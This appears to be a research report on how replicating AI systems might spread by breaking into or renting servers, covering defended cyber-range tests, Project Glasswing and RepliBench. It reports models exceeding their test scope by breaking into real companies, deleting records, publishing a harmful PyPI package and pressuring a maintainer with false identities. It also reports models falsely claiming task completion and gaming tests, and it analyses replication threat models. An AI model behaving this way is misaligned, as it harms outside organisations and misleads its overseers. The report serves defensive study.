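An attempt in this experiment succeeded if the model could run commands on the server. The model did not have to gain administrator control or reach other machines, and there were no decoys or active defences. All 30 flaws were already public, some for a decade, so the targets resemble the neglected servers in the patching statistics more than well-kept ones. However, the researchers usually stopped an attempt after 40 minutes or 40 steps, and found that the strongest models failed mostly because they had limited tools or used them clumsily. Better tools and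 more time would probably have raised the scores.

### The same attack with and without a defender

To measure what defences contribute, researchers have to run the same attacker against the same network with and without them. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison. The attacker was a single AI agent or a team of agents, depending on the test. In the defended runs, another AI agent secured the machines, watched for intruders and responded during the attack. The next table shows the results with Claude Opus 4.6 as the defender.

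| Simulated network | Attacker's success without a defender | With Claude Opus 4.6 defending |
|---|---|---|
| Small public test network (6 machines) | 100% of the target data | 0% |
| Larger public test network (30 machines) | 100% of the target data | 0% |
| Military intelligence exercise | All 16 machines | None |
| Company exercise | 11 of 13 machines | 45% fewer, or about 6 |

In the company exercise, the attacker also advanced only a third as fast. Even this weakest result could stop a population of copies from growing. If a defender cut successful takeovers by 45%, the reproduction number of 1.4 in the first section's invented example would fall to 0.77.

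But the choice of defender mattered a great deal. In the company exercise, a smaller model called alias2-mini detected the attacker ten times sooner than Opus 4.6 did. The attacker still took 11 of the 13 machines, as many as with no defender, because alias2-mini failed to replace the stolen credentials and locked itself out of the systems it was protecting.

The zeros for the two public test networks come from the best of three ways of placing the defender. In one of the three, a single agent had full control over every machine and could secure the entire network within minutes. Few companies would give an AI agent that much control, and an intruder who captured the agent would gain the same control. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of securing the machines from that of watching for intruders. Some of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which has an interest in showing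 that AI agents are good defenders, and others work for a company that sells simulated exercises.

Ordinary commercial security products are harder to evaluate in this way. Prinos and Brush (*Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, 2026) set an automated attacker against a network protected by Microsoft Defender XDR, a product that monitors computers and responds to suspicious activity. They point out that such products now contain AI components that make their own decisions and that outsiders can't inspect. When an attack fails, it can therefore be hard to tell whether the owner's settings or the product's own decisions stopped it.

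The consulting firm Booz Allen has also tested models on a defended network. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that only Claude Mythos got from first access to full control. Booz Allen checked the models' progress against network traffic, security logs and intrusion sensors rather than relying on the models' own accounts. It gave them no supporting software, known as a harness, so the test probably understates what the other models could do with a good one. The defences failed to stop Mythos, but measuring how much they slowed it would take another run without them.

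### Four incidents at Anthropic

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic searched the records of its own security tests. In each test, a model had to break into a fictional company and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three cases on July 30. The table adds details from the company's fuller September assessment (Anthropic, 2026).

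| Model | Kind of weakness | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Basic flaws in the systems of a real company with the same name as the fictional one | Took credentials, reached a database with several hundred rows of live data, and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Outside systems that automatically installed newly published software | Ran code on 15 systems, then used one security company's credentials to enter its live database |
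| An internal research model | Credentials left on a public page and a common flaw in a web application | Broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real |

Anthropic found the fourth incident in August. It happened in January 2026, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. The company then searched about 481 million records, a much wider set that included many tests unrelated to security, and found no other cases as serious as these four.

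None of the first three incidents required a complex vulnerability. The models typically exploited weak passwords and services that required no login. These are the same kinds of weakness that let people into cloud accounts and Ray clusters, and software updates would not have fixed most of them.

Anthropic could reach only two victims at first, and neither had noticed anything. The company identified the three incidents on July 24 and notified the victims three days later. The earliest of the three dated from April, so it may have gone unnoticed for nearly three months. The case from January went unnoticed for about seven months. These delays are not directly comparable with Mandiant's median dwell time of 14 days, because the models were no longer inside after runs that involved only about 10 to 34 hours of active work each.

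One defence did work quickly. After Mythos 5 published its harmful package on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software comes, the site's automatic checks removed it within an hour. The model had also spent most of a session of nearly 1,900 actions creating an account there. But the package ran on 15 systems before it was removed. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolation to inspect them, which would explain why they installed it so soon and why the damage was small.

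In July, Anthropic blamed the incidents mostly on the faulty set-up. By September, it had concluded that the models had also behaved badly, explaining away evidence that their targets were real and pursuing the task recklessly. In a simulated repeat of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. None of the models in the real incidents tried to copy itself or pursued a goal beyond its assigned task.

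Other developers have had similar accidents. CNN reported in August 2026 that a Meta model had entered another company's systems during a test, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had done so at three companies. Meta and Google confirmed the intrusions.

### An attempt through the software supply chain

Most companies run software that includes code written by strangers. In a supply-chain attack, an intruder slips a harmful change into a widely used program and can then get onto the computers of everyone who installs it. Fast patching does not protect against this and may do harm, because the owners who update first are the first to install the harmful version.

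AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how, during an AISI test in July 2026, an agent running on Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, then used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. On July 28, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. They stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, about three days after the behaviour had begun.

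The maintainer's refusal protected everyone who used the project, however secure their own servers were. But PyPI published Mythos 5's package without a person approving it first. Human review is slower and depends on the reviewer being alert, and AISI warns that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow. Many open-source projects have only a few maintainers, who could not review a large number of convincing submissions with the same care.

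In September, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models did.

### Why the incidents give no success rate

Almost all disclosed incidents are successful intrusions, because companies search their records for cases in which a model got into somebody's systems. If a model tries a few passwords and stops, the company has nothing to disclose. Without a count of those failures, nobody can calculate how often attempts succeed.

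Anthropic's figures don't give a reliable success rate for attacks on real companies. Six of the 141,006 runs in its first review led to a break-in, or about 0.004%, but most of those runs probably never touched a real company's systems, so they don't count as failed attacks. The research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company, but scanning is only a first look, and the model may have seriously attacked just a few of them.

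The same selection distorts the evidence on detection. An organisation that spotted the model early and shut it out would not be on the list, because there would have been no unauthorised access to report. The silence of the organisations on Anthropic's list therefore can't show that most organisations would miss such an intruder. The list of weaknesses is also biased, because a model that can look at thousands of systems ends up in the worst-protected ones. It is good evidence that such systems exist and that models find them, but they may be far from typical.

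Unusually, AISI's July report also counts runs without incidents. It covers 122 runs, and in 10 of them an agent took some unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, a rate of about 21% for that model. This rate measures how often the model tried, under conditions that encouraged it to. None of the serious attempts succeeded, but ten failures are too few to rule out a success rate as high as 26%. Some agents also reused accounts and files that others had left behind, which makes the ten failures weaker evidence than ten independent ones would be.

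In tests on simulated networks, researchers count every failure, but they deliberately build in a route for the attacker. Suppose that a model takes over 70% of networks with such a route, and that only one real network in 50 has one. The model would then take over 1.4% of real networks. Nobody knows what proportion of real networks have such a route, and it probably differs a great deal between well-run companies and neglected servers.

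A planned test on a real network avoids both faults. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues mention one at a university with 8,000 machines, in which ARTEMIS, a system of AI agents, outperformed nine of ten human testers. That result compares the agents with people, but it doesn't show how often they would succeed across many organisations. AISI said in April that it would also track how AI-driven intrusion tests perform on real systems.

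### Do well-defended networks hold?

The case for optimism is that a good defender reduced the attacker's success to zero in three of the four comparisons by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, and one careful maintainer defeated Mythos 5. The companies that Anthropic's models broke into had left basic weaknesses unfixed. No published test shows a model reliably getting into well-defended networks, although Mythos completed Booz Allen's exercise and OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face.

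Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argue that AI agents' speed and numbers could overwhelm defences built for human attackers. Agents could work on thousands of targets at once and vary their methods, so warning signs learned from one attack would soon be out of date. The report cites a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's Claude Code against about 30 organisations in 2025, with AI agents doing 80 to 90% of the work. Mittelsteadt and colleagues also expect even modest improvements in detection to reduce attackers' success sharply.

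A simple calculation helps to show when numbers matter. Suppose that each attempt has a 0.5% chance of getting in and a 4.5% chance of causing the network to shut the attacker out for good. If the attacker keeps trying until one or the other happens:

chance of getting in first = 0.5 / (0.5 + 4.5) = 10%

An attacker can't improve these odds by working faster, because every extra attempt carries the same risk of being shut out. If better detection raises that risk from 4.5% to 9.5% per attempt, the attacker's chance of getting in halves to 5%.

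If a network has no automatic blocking, an attacker doesn't risk being blocked until a person responds to the alerts, and agents can make far more attempts in that time than a human intruder can. Speed and numbers therefore help most against networks that rely on people to respond. Automatic blocking removes much of that advantage, but many owners hesitate to use it because it sometimes interrupts legitimate work.

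A replicating AI can also try many targets, because it can run on any suitable server. If it had a 10% chance of breaking into each company's network, it would get into about 100 of every 1,000 it tried.

An AI would still have to break into new hosts often enough to replace the copies it loses. At a success rate of 0.5% per attempt, a copy needs 200 attempts on average to gain one new host. If each attempt takes 50 minutes, as assumed earlier for Palisade's agents, this would take about seven days of constant work. Copies that lasted less than a week on such networks would die out, even though some of their attacks succeeded. An AI that looked for badly protected systems first, as Anthropic's research model in effect did, would need far fewer attempts.

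## Project Glasswing and the repair of flaws found by AI

A model that can find a way into a server can also help defenders find and repair the flaw it would exploit. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Claude Mythos models for this purpose. Anthropic publishes running totals for part of the programme, so outsiders can partly check whether AI is improving software security faster than it helps intruders.

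### Who has access and what they search

Glasswing began with about 50 partners that build or maintain software that the internet and other essential infrastructure depend on, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more. In October, the company merged the programme with a separate one for security professionals and created three levels of access, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

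In the first month of searching their own software, the partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Most partners have not published how many flaws they repaired.

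Anthropic itself searches open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, and had scanned more than 1,000 projects by May. Volunteers maintain many of these projects. The published findings include flaws in the Linux operating system, the web server nginx, and Firecracker, a program that separates customers' virtual servers on one physical machine. Much of this software runs in data centres, so repairing it could protect the kind of server a replicating AI would need.

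### From discovery to installation

Claude first produces a candidate flaw, which may be a program crash or only a suspicion that something is wrong. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce the problem, judges how serious it is and writes a report for the project's maintainers, often with a suggested fix. Anthropic sends unchecked candidates to maintainers who ask for everything at once. The maintainers then write and release a fix, and everyone who runs the software has to install the new version.

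The table shows how many flaws had reached each stage by November 2, 2026, according to the dashboard kept by Anthropic (2026).

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Claude found a candidate | 37,966 |
| A security firm reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The firm confirmed it | 6,009 |
| Maintainers received a report | 5,087 |
| Maintainers replied | 3,635 |
| Maintainers released a fix | 629 |
| Owners installed the fix | unknown |

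Firms had reviewed 1,862 of the 5,087 reports but not the other 3,225. About 28,000 other candidates had not been reviewed by a firm or sent to a maintainer. Anthropic calls human review the step that limits the whole process. It also has confirmed flaws that it hasn't yet had the capacity to report to the people who could fix them.

The second long delay comes after maintainers receive the report of a flaw. In May, Anthropic said that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. But by then maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, so the average presumably reflected the quickest repairs. Several maintainers said they were short of time, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

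Anthropic has tried to shorten the first delay by letting maintainers do the checking. *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (Anthropic, 2026) introduced OSS Scanner, a free service that scans a project and sends the results straight to its maintainers. This gets reports out sooner but adds to the maintainers' work. The popular download tool curl received 45 reports. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, had analysed 34 by early November and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and 6 were minor.

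Some maintainers also seem to have received reports of the same flaw more than once. By October, Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports, but its November dashboard lists only 3,225. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the total fell because many findings turned out to be duplicates of Anthropic's other findings.

Glasswing does least to speed up the last stage, which is installing the fixes. Server owners often take weeks or months to install even urgent ones, for instance when a hospital puts off restarting its servers, and finding flaws faster with AI doesn't shorten that delay.

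### How many flaws have been fixed

VulnCheck, a security company that sells vulnerability data, reviewed the programme in November using Anthropic's ledger, a public list of the flaws Anthropic has reported or plans to report. The ledger marked 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported, so maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws they knew about. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls this a staggering failure and notes that the ledger had gained only 15 fixes since September.

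The dashboard's figure of 629 fixes gives a rate of 12%. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the two and found VulnCheck had copied its numbers correctly but chosen the less favourable count. Anthropic doesn't explain why its pages disagree, and it had not answered Poireault's request for comment when the article appeared.

The dashboard also shows that repairs are continuing. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the dashboard showed 421 fixes in September, so maintainers released about 208 more in the next two months. The 421 fixes were about 18% of the roughly 2,300 reports in the ledger at that time. The number of fixes then grew by half while the number of reports more than doubled, so the rate fell to 12%. A low rate can therefore mean that Anthropic has recently sent a lot of reports, many of which will still lead to repairs.

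False reports also lower the rate because they never lead to a fix. If the unchecked reports were wrong as often as those to curl (19 out of 34), about 1,800 of the 3,225 would need no repair, and the rate for the rest would be 19%. However, one project is too few for a reliable estimate. Maintainers also fix some flaws without announcing it, and Anthropic may miss those fixes. The ledger leaves out everything that partners repair in their own products.

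Anthropic defines a duplicate as a flaw that Claude found twice. The number of duplicates rose from 2 to more than 1,600 in two months. VulnCheck takes them as a sign that other people found and fixed the flaws while Anthropic waited, but under Anthropic's definition they are weak evidence for that. Maintainers had already patched 18 of the published flaws before Anthropic reported them, which supports VulnCheck's point better.

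Other parts of the criticism are valid. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Anthropic reports that 94.2% of reviewed findings were real, but firms have reviewed only a sixth of all candidates, and the figure includes flaws that maintainers already knew about or don't intend to fix.

### Shorter deadlines

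Someone who finds a flaw usually keeps it secret for a while so that the maintainers can fix it. Anthropic allowed 90 days for this, but from January 2027 it will allow 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, according to Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). The company argues that a flaw no longer stays private for months, because another model is increasingly likely to find it.

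An invented example shows why this matters. If outsiders have the same chance of finding a given flaw every month, then:

chance that someone else finds it = 1 − (1 − monthly chance)^months

If the monthly chance is 2%, the risk over three months is only about 6%, and there is little reason to hurry. If better models raise the monthly chance to 20%, the risk rises from 20% over one month to 49% over three.

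But a shorter deadline reduces the danger only if it makes maintainers work faster. If the deadline passes without a fix, publishing the flaw alerts intruders before a patch exists. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows 14 more days for maintainers who are making progress, and the company will agree separate schedules for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure software. It has also given another 30 days to maintainers of software with serious flaws already past the 90-day limit, but extra time does not help abandoned projects.

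After a fix comes out, Anthropic will wait 30 days before publishing full technical details, to give owners time to install it. This delay gives less protection than it used to, because the fix itself shows which part of the program was faulty, and a model like Mythos can write an exploit from that information within hours.

### The surge in recorded flaws

Glasswing accounts for very little of the recent growth in known vulnerabilities. Of the 93,450 entries published in the public catalogue in 2026 by early November, VulnCheck traced 442, about 0.5%, to Anthropic. By mid-November the total had passed 100,000, more than twice the figure for all of 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Microsoft alone fixed over 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any full year before 2026, and credits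 language models for the volume, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026).

This doesn't mean that software has become worse, because most of these flaws had probably existed for years before anyone recorded them. Somebody can fix a flaw once it is recorded, but each new fix adds to the work of people who already leave most cases open after the first week.

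Clubic also reported that attackers still use about 1.4% of recorded flaws. Because the total has doubled, a steady share means that the number of flaws attackers use has doubled too, from fewer than 700 a year earlier to 1,400 (1.4% of 100,000). But Garrity, who compiles VulnCheck's data, said in a podcast by Open Source Security (2026) that far more flaws were recorded in the first half of 2026 while the number under attack was not growing, which would mean that the share had fallen. The two accounts may differ because they cover different months, and because attacks often come to light long after a flaw is published.

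If Garrity's account is right, AI has so far helped people find flaws more than it has helped criminals use them. Attackers had used only 2 of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic, which is encouraging, although many of the 442 had not been public for long. Owners would still have to pick out about the same number of dangerous flaws from a list twice as long.

### Who gains more from AI

The defenders' greatest advantage is that one repair can protect everyone who installs it. When the maintainers of Linux fix a flaw, an exploit for it stops working on every updated machine, and an intruder who spent months on that exploit has to start again. Developers can also search their code for flaws before they release it, when intruders don't yet have a copy. Anthropic expects this to make software much safer eventually, but warns of new risks while people find flaws quickly but patch them slowly.

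An intruder, on the other hand, needs only one flaw that the defenders have missed. Suppose that a program has 100 serious flaws and that an intruder has a 10% chance of finding each one. If the developers repair 80 of them first, the chance that the intruder finds at least one of the remaining 20 is:

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

If developers repair 98 of the flaws, an intruder's chance of success falls to 19%. Most of the benefit comes at the end, when few flaws are left, so developers who stop after repairing the first 80 gain little protection against a persistent intruder. The example assumes that an intruder needs only one flaw, but breaking into a server with good segmentation may require several.

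An intruder also needs only one machine whose owner hasn't installed the fix, although a growing population of AI copies would have to keep finding more.

AI could help defenders more if it fixed flaws reliably as well as finding them. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the password-manager company 1Password asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complicated flaws. The models rarely closed every route to a flaw without changing how the program behaved. They often fixed only part of the problem, or added a check that passed the tests but left the cause in place. Six difficult cases can't show how models do on ordinary flaws, and newer models may do better. But a bad fix can be worse than an unresolved report, because it leads people to believe the flaw is gone.

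### A four-month head start

Glasswing is based on the idea that defenders should get a powerful model before everyone else. Halstead and Righetti had asked about a similar policy in the first wave of their survey. Under that policy, four large software companies (Microsoft, Meta, Apple and Google) and three organisations of vetted bug hunters would receive an unrestricted model that could develop elite exploits. The public would get a version with safeguards, and after four months anyone could download the model without them.

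The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought this would make a worm attack costing over $10 billion less likely than immediate release to everyone. Respondents disagreed widely about how much, and some expected only a small effect. Many doubted that four months would be enough, because defenders have so much software to protect and may find more flaws than they can sort by importance. Others argued that the later release would undo much of the benefit, since attackers could then use the model for as long as they liked.

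The respondents answered before Mythos existed, but Glasswing offers a partial test of their doubts. After nearly seven months, three quarters of the open-source candidate flaws had not been reviewed, and maintainers had fixed an eighth of the flaws reported to them. So four months would have been far too short for volunteer projects, though ample for Mozilla. Glasswing is also broader than the policy in the survey, with about 200 organisations instead of seven.

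How long the head start lasts depends on how soon others have comparable models. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the best private ones by four to seven months, which would end Glasswing's lead between August and November 2026. The lead in writing exploits may last longer, because Kimi K3 was much worse at writing them than at moving through a network. But Glasswing may have had a shorter lead in finding flaws from the start. Aspen Digital mentions a claim by the security company Aisle that freely available models with a good harness can match Mythos's findings in some open-source programs.

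### Which servers become safer first

Repair is fastest where the same organisation owns the code and machines and employs the staff who update them. In the first three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool for businesses, customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities, more than three times as many as open-source maintainers had fixed by November. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to businesses fixing their own code. It has also repaired more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

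Large cloud providers are in the same position, since they write much of the software that runs their data centres and can update thousands of machines without anyone else's permission. Oracle, for example, is finding and fixing flaws in its products and cloud several times faster than before. There are few such companies, but they own a great many GPUs, so their repairs matter disproportionately for replication. But these repairs don't protect customers' neglected servers or badly secured accounts.

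Computers that update themselves get fixes next, followed by servers that somebody has to update by hand. Hospitals and public utilities often can't take their systems offline, and IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* warns that many systems stay unpatched for months or years after a fix exists.

Some machines will never get the fix. The manufacturer of a cheap television box may have stopped supporting it, and the person who set up a rented server may have left the company. No fix exists for an open Ray cluster. As AI finds more vulnerabilities in old software and maintainers publish the repairs, intruders will learn more ways into machines that nobody updates.

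## Renting computers instead of breaking in: RepliBench and identity checks

An AI that rents a server doesn't need a vulnerability, so patching won't keep it out. If renting is easy enough, server security can do little to limit replication. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) defines an AI as capable of autonomous replication to the extent that it can make money, use money or other resources to get more computing power, and install its own weights on new systems.

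An AI might also run copies of itself on its developer's computers, where the security of outside servers is irrelevant. Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a new insider risk* lists self-replication among the behaviours that could make a model an insider threat.

### What RepliBench tested

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published RepliBench in 2025. Its 86 tasks, grouped into 20 families, cover the four areas in the table. The researchers tested each skill separately and, where they could, simulated outside services such as cloud providers and payment companies.

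| Area | Example of a task | Results in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | Copy a model's weights to another server despite security measures | Succeeded against simple measures, struggled with realistic ones |
| Obtaining money or computers | Open an account with a simulated cloud provider | Ordered suitable servers and handled cryptocurrency payments, but failed the identity check |
| Installing copies | Set up copies across a network that can make further copies | Struggled |
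| Persistence | Set up a system for controlling a network of machines | Struggled to build anything robust |

The AI Security Institute reports that the best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries in 15 of the 20 task families. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it did so in 9. If the tries are independent, a model needs a success rate of only 6.7% per try to have an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten. Ten tries is reasonable for installing software, but a cloud provider may well block an applicant long before the tenth failed identity check.

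Banks and some other businesses use "know your customer" (KYC) checks to confirm who a customer is. Every model completely failed RepliBench's version of these checks. AISI concluded that models would have serious difficulty using the ordinary financial system without a human helper. It also expected later models to do much better on this task, so the failures of early 2025 models give little reassurance about current ones.

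Some of the other scores may also understate what the models could do. Models sometimes reported finishing a task without doing anything, refused to continue once they noticed the simulation, or skipped steps that seemed unethical. On the other hand, a simulated provider has no fraud department that might close the account a week later, so renting from a real one may be harder.

### Results since then

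AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives results for 11 of the 20 families. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did best at obtaining money and computers, and worst at installing copies and keeping them running. AISI still thought models unlikely to replicate under real conditions, and had seen none try to do so spontaneously.

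The 60% is an average over separate tasks, and an AI has to complete several of them in a row. With an independent 60% chance at each of four steps, it would complete all four 13% of the time. An AI could also average 75% by always succeeding at three steps and always failing the identity check, but it couldn't rent from a provider that requires one. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could replicate outside the test.

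Models have since become much better at the step they found hard in 2025. In tests by Air and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 installed a working model in most of its runs. In tests by Zhou and Freeman, GLM-5.2 completed the whole process on simulated household devices. Neither set of tests involved renting a computer.

During the intrusions of 2026, Claude Mythos 5 opened an account on the software site PyPI, so current models can get through at least some sign-up procedures, though slowly. Opening an account to publish free software is a much easier test than opening one that lets a stranger use thousands of dollars' worth of computing before the first bill.

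### The price of a copy

Air and colleagues give a price of $5 to $8 an hour for the two H100s that run Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which comes to $3,650 to $5,840 for a 730-hour month. The single A100 that runs Qwen3.6-27B costs $730 to $1,460 a month.

Buying a zero-day exploit costs more than renting unless the intruder can use it on many servers. In 2023, the broker Operation Zero offered up to $200,000 for a firewall exploit, which would pay for the two H100s for 34 to 55 months. If an intruder keeps each hijacked server for 14 days, and each has two H100s, every server saves $1,680 to $2,688 in rent, so a $200,000 exploit pays for itself after about 75 to 120 servers. An AI that uses a stolen password, an old vulnerability or an exploit it has written itself may spend far less, and breaking in could then become cheaper than renting after only a few servers.

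Once breaking into a GPU server costs more than renting one, further security makes no difference to an AI that can rent. It still matters for an AI that has no money or that no provider will accept as a customer. Strict identity checks would make existing customers' accounts more valuable to a thief, because their owners have already passed them.

### Earning the rent

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, examine whether an AI could pay its own way. In their model, an agent can support itself when:

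expected income ≥ running the model + outside tools + servers + payment fees + failed attempts

Their evidence that agents can earn this much is thin. They cite a developer's report of an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That is roughly $870 a month, enough for an A100 at the lowest price but less than a quarter of the rent for two H100s. The $200 is also before costs. Qu and colleagues point out that researchers lack good tests measuring an agent's income and expenses together.

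They also cite the Remote Labor Index, a test made up of freelance projects such as 3D animation and architectural design. One of the best agents of 2025 completed only 2.5% of the projects. Models have improved so much since then that this result is a poor guide to what they could earn now. Qu and colleagues add that an agent could survive on one narrow kind of work, or on occasional profitable periods, without being good at most jobs.

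To multiply, copies must earn more than their rent, because each new copy needs money to start. Suppose a copy earns 10% more than it spends and gives each new copy one month's expenses. It needs ten months to save that much, so if every copy does the same, the population doubles every ten months. If each copy earned twice what it spent, the population would double every month. Palisade's agents were far faster, needing less than an hour to make a copy on a hijacked server.

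Account closures could stop the slower population. If a copy with a 10% surplus loses its money when the provider shuts it down, it has to last ten months on average to replace itself. But if another copy holds the money, that copy can rent a replacement elsewhere. Qu and colleagues suggest the law should allow authorities to freeze or seize an AI's funds. They note that nobody can switch off a cryptocurrency wallet from within the payment network, so the authorities would probably have to act through the businesses that accept the coins.

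An AI under pressure to cover its costs might turn to crime. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent built to earn money could find that spam or fraud pays better than honest work, even if its developer never intended that. They expect training a model to respect legal and ethical limits to reduce this risk, but not eliminate it.

### How Charles Parks got $3.5 million of computing

A customer who gets computing by fraud doesn't need an income to pay for it. From January to August 2021, Charles Parks of Omaha, Nebraska, defrauded two well-known cloud providers of more than $3.5 million of computing and used it to mine nearly $1 million of cryptocurrency. *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme*, a press release from the US Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York, describes the case.

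Parks registered many accounts under various names and company affiliations. He told one provider that he was building an online training business for 10,000 students, but neither the business nor the students existed. The providers gave him higher limits and other privileges. According to the same office's *Nebraska Man Indicted for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme* (2024), they also let him defer payment.

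At the rental prices given by Air and colleagues, $3.5 million would keep about 75 to 120 copies of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B running for eight months. An AI could use all of that time to look for more computers or money, whereas Parks mined less than 30 cents' worth of cryptocurrency for each dollar of computing.

Prosecutors did not explain in these announcements what exposed the scheme. The providers noticed warning signs and asked Parks about questionable data usage and his growing unpaid balances, but he deflected their inquiries. They seem to have been better at detecting problems than at responding to them. If a provider automatically suspends GPU servers when a bill is overdue, a customer can't keep them running by persuading an employee. Requiring payment in advance would have protected the providers even better, although it wouldn't stop an AI that has money.

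The police arrested Parks in April 2024, more than two and a half years after the fraud ended. He pleaded guilty that December, and in August 2025 a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison. The prospect of prison may deter people from releasing a worm, but it has no obvious effect on an AI acting alone. Even a successful prosecution would come too late to limit the number of copies.

The fraud case shows that two large providers could lose millions of dollars of computing to one person over several months, even though they had asked that person questions. It doesn't show how often providers' checks fail, because people whom providers turn away at sign-up rarely appear in court records. The case also dates from 2021, and providers may have tightened their procedures since.

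### Rules on identifying customers

Cloud providers already collect customers' names, billing addresses, card details and internet addresses, according to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024). They need most of this for billing. But as the Parks case shows, they can collect a name without confirming it.

In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed making identity checks compulsory. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* explains that American companies that rent out computing, and their foreign resellers, would have to identify customers, monitor them and report to the government. The identification requirement covers foreign customers, so providers would presumably have to check everyone at least enough to tell who is foreign. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database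 of AI policy, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted.

The rules that have taken effect are meant to keep advanced chips from China and other restricted countries. One set of US conditions for selling chips to China, published in January (Federal Register, 2026), requires the buyer to check customers rigorously so that unauthorised parties can't use the chips remotely.

A broader rule followed on November 19, 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around export restrictions by renting chips in third countries. Exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to any company that is based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in Macau or a country under a US arms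 embargo, such as China.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chips' combined computing power. An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. One copy of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B needs two H100s, so an AI could run hundreds of copies in one data centre without reaching the threshold. Even above the threshold, the rule would apply only if the AI rented through a company from one of the listed countries. The rule may still help indirectly, because Morrison Foerster advises data-centre operators to review how they vet their customers.

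Researchers' proposals have a similar gap. *Governing Through the Cloud* recommends close checks on customers who run the most advanced AI work, and argues that this is practical because there are so few of them. A replicating AI would look more like a student or a small company. Lowering the threshold for these checks to two GPUs would subject a huge number of ordinary customers to them, adding cost and reducing privacy.

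Asking customers what they plan to do with the computers wouldn't solve this. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) notes that providers find such statements hard to verify. Some providers design services so that they can't see a customer's data, and banks and hospitals may have good reasons to want that privacy.

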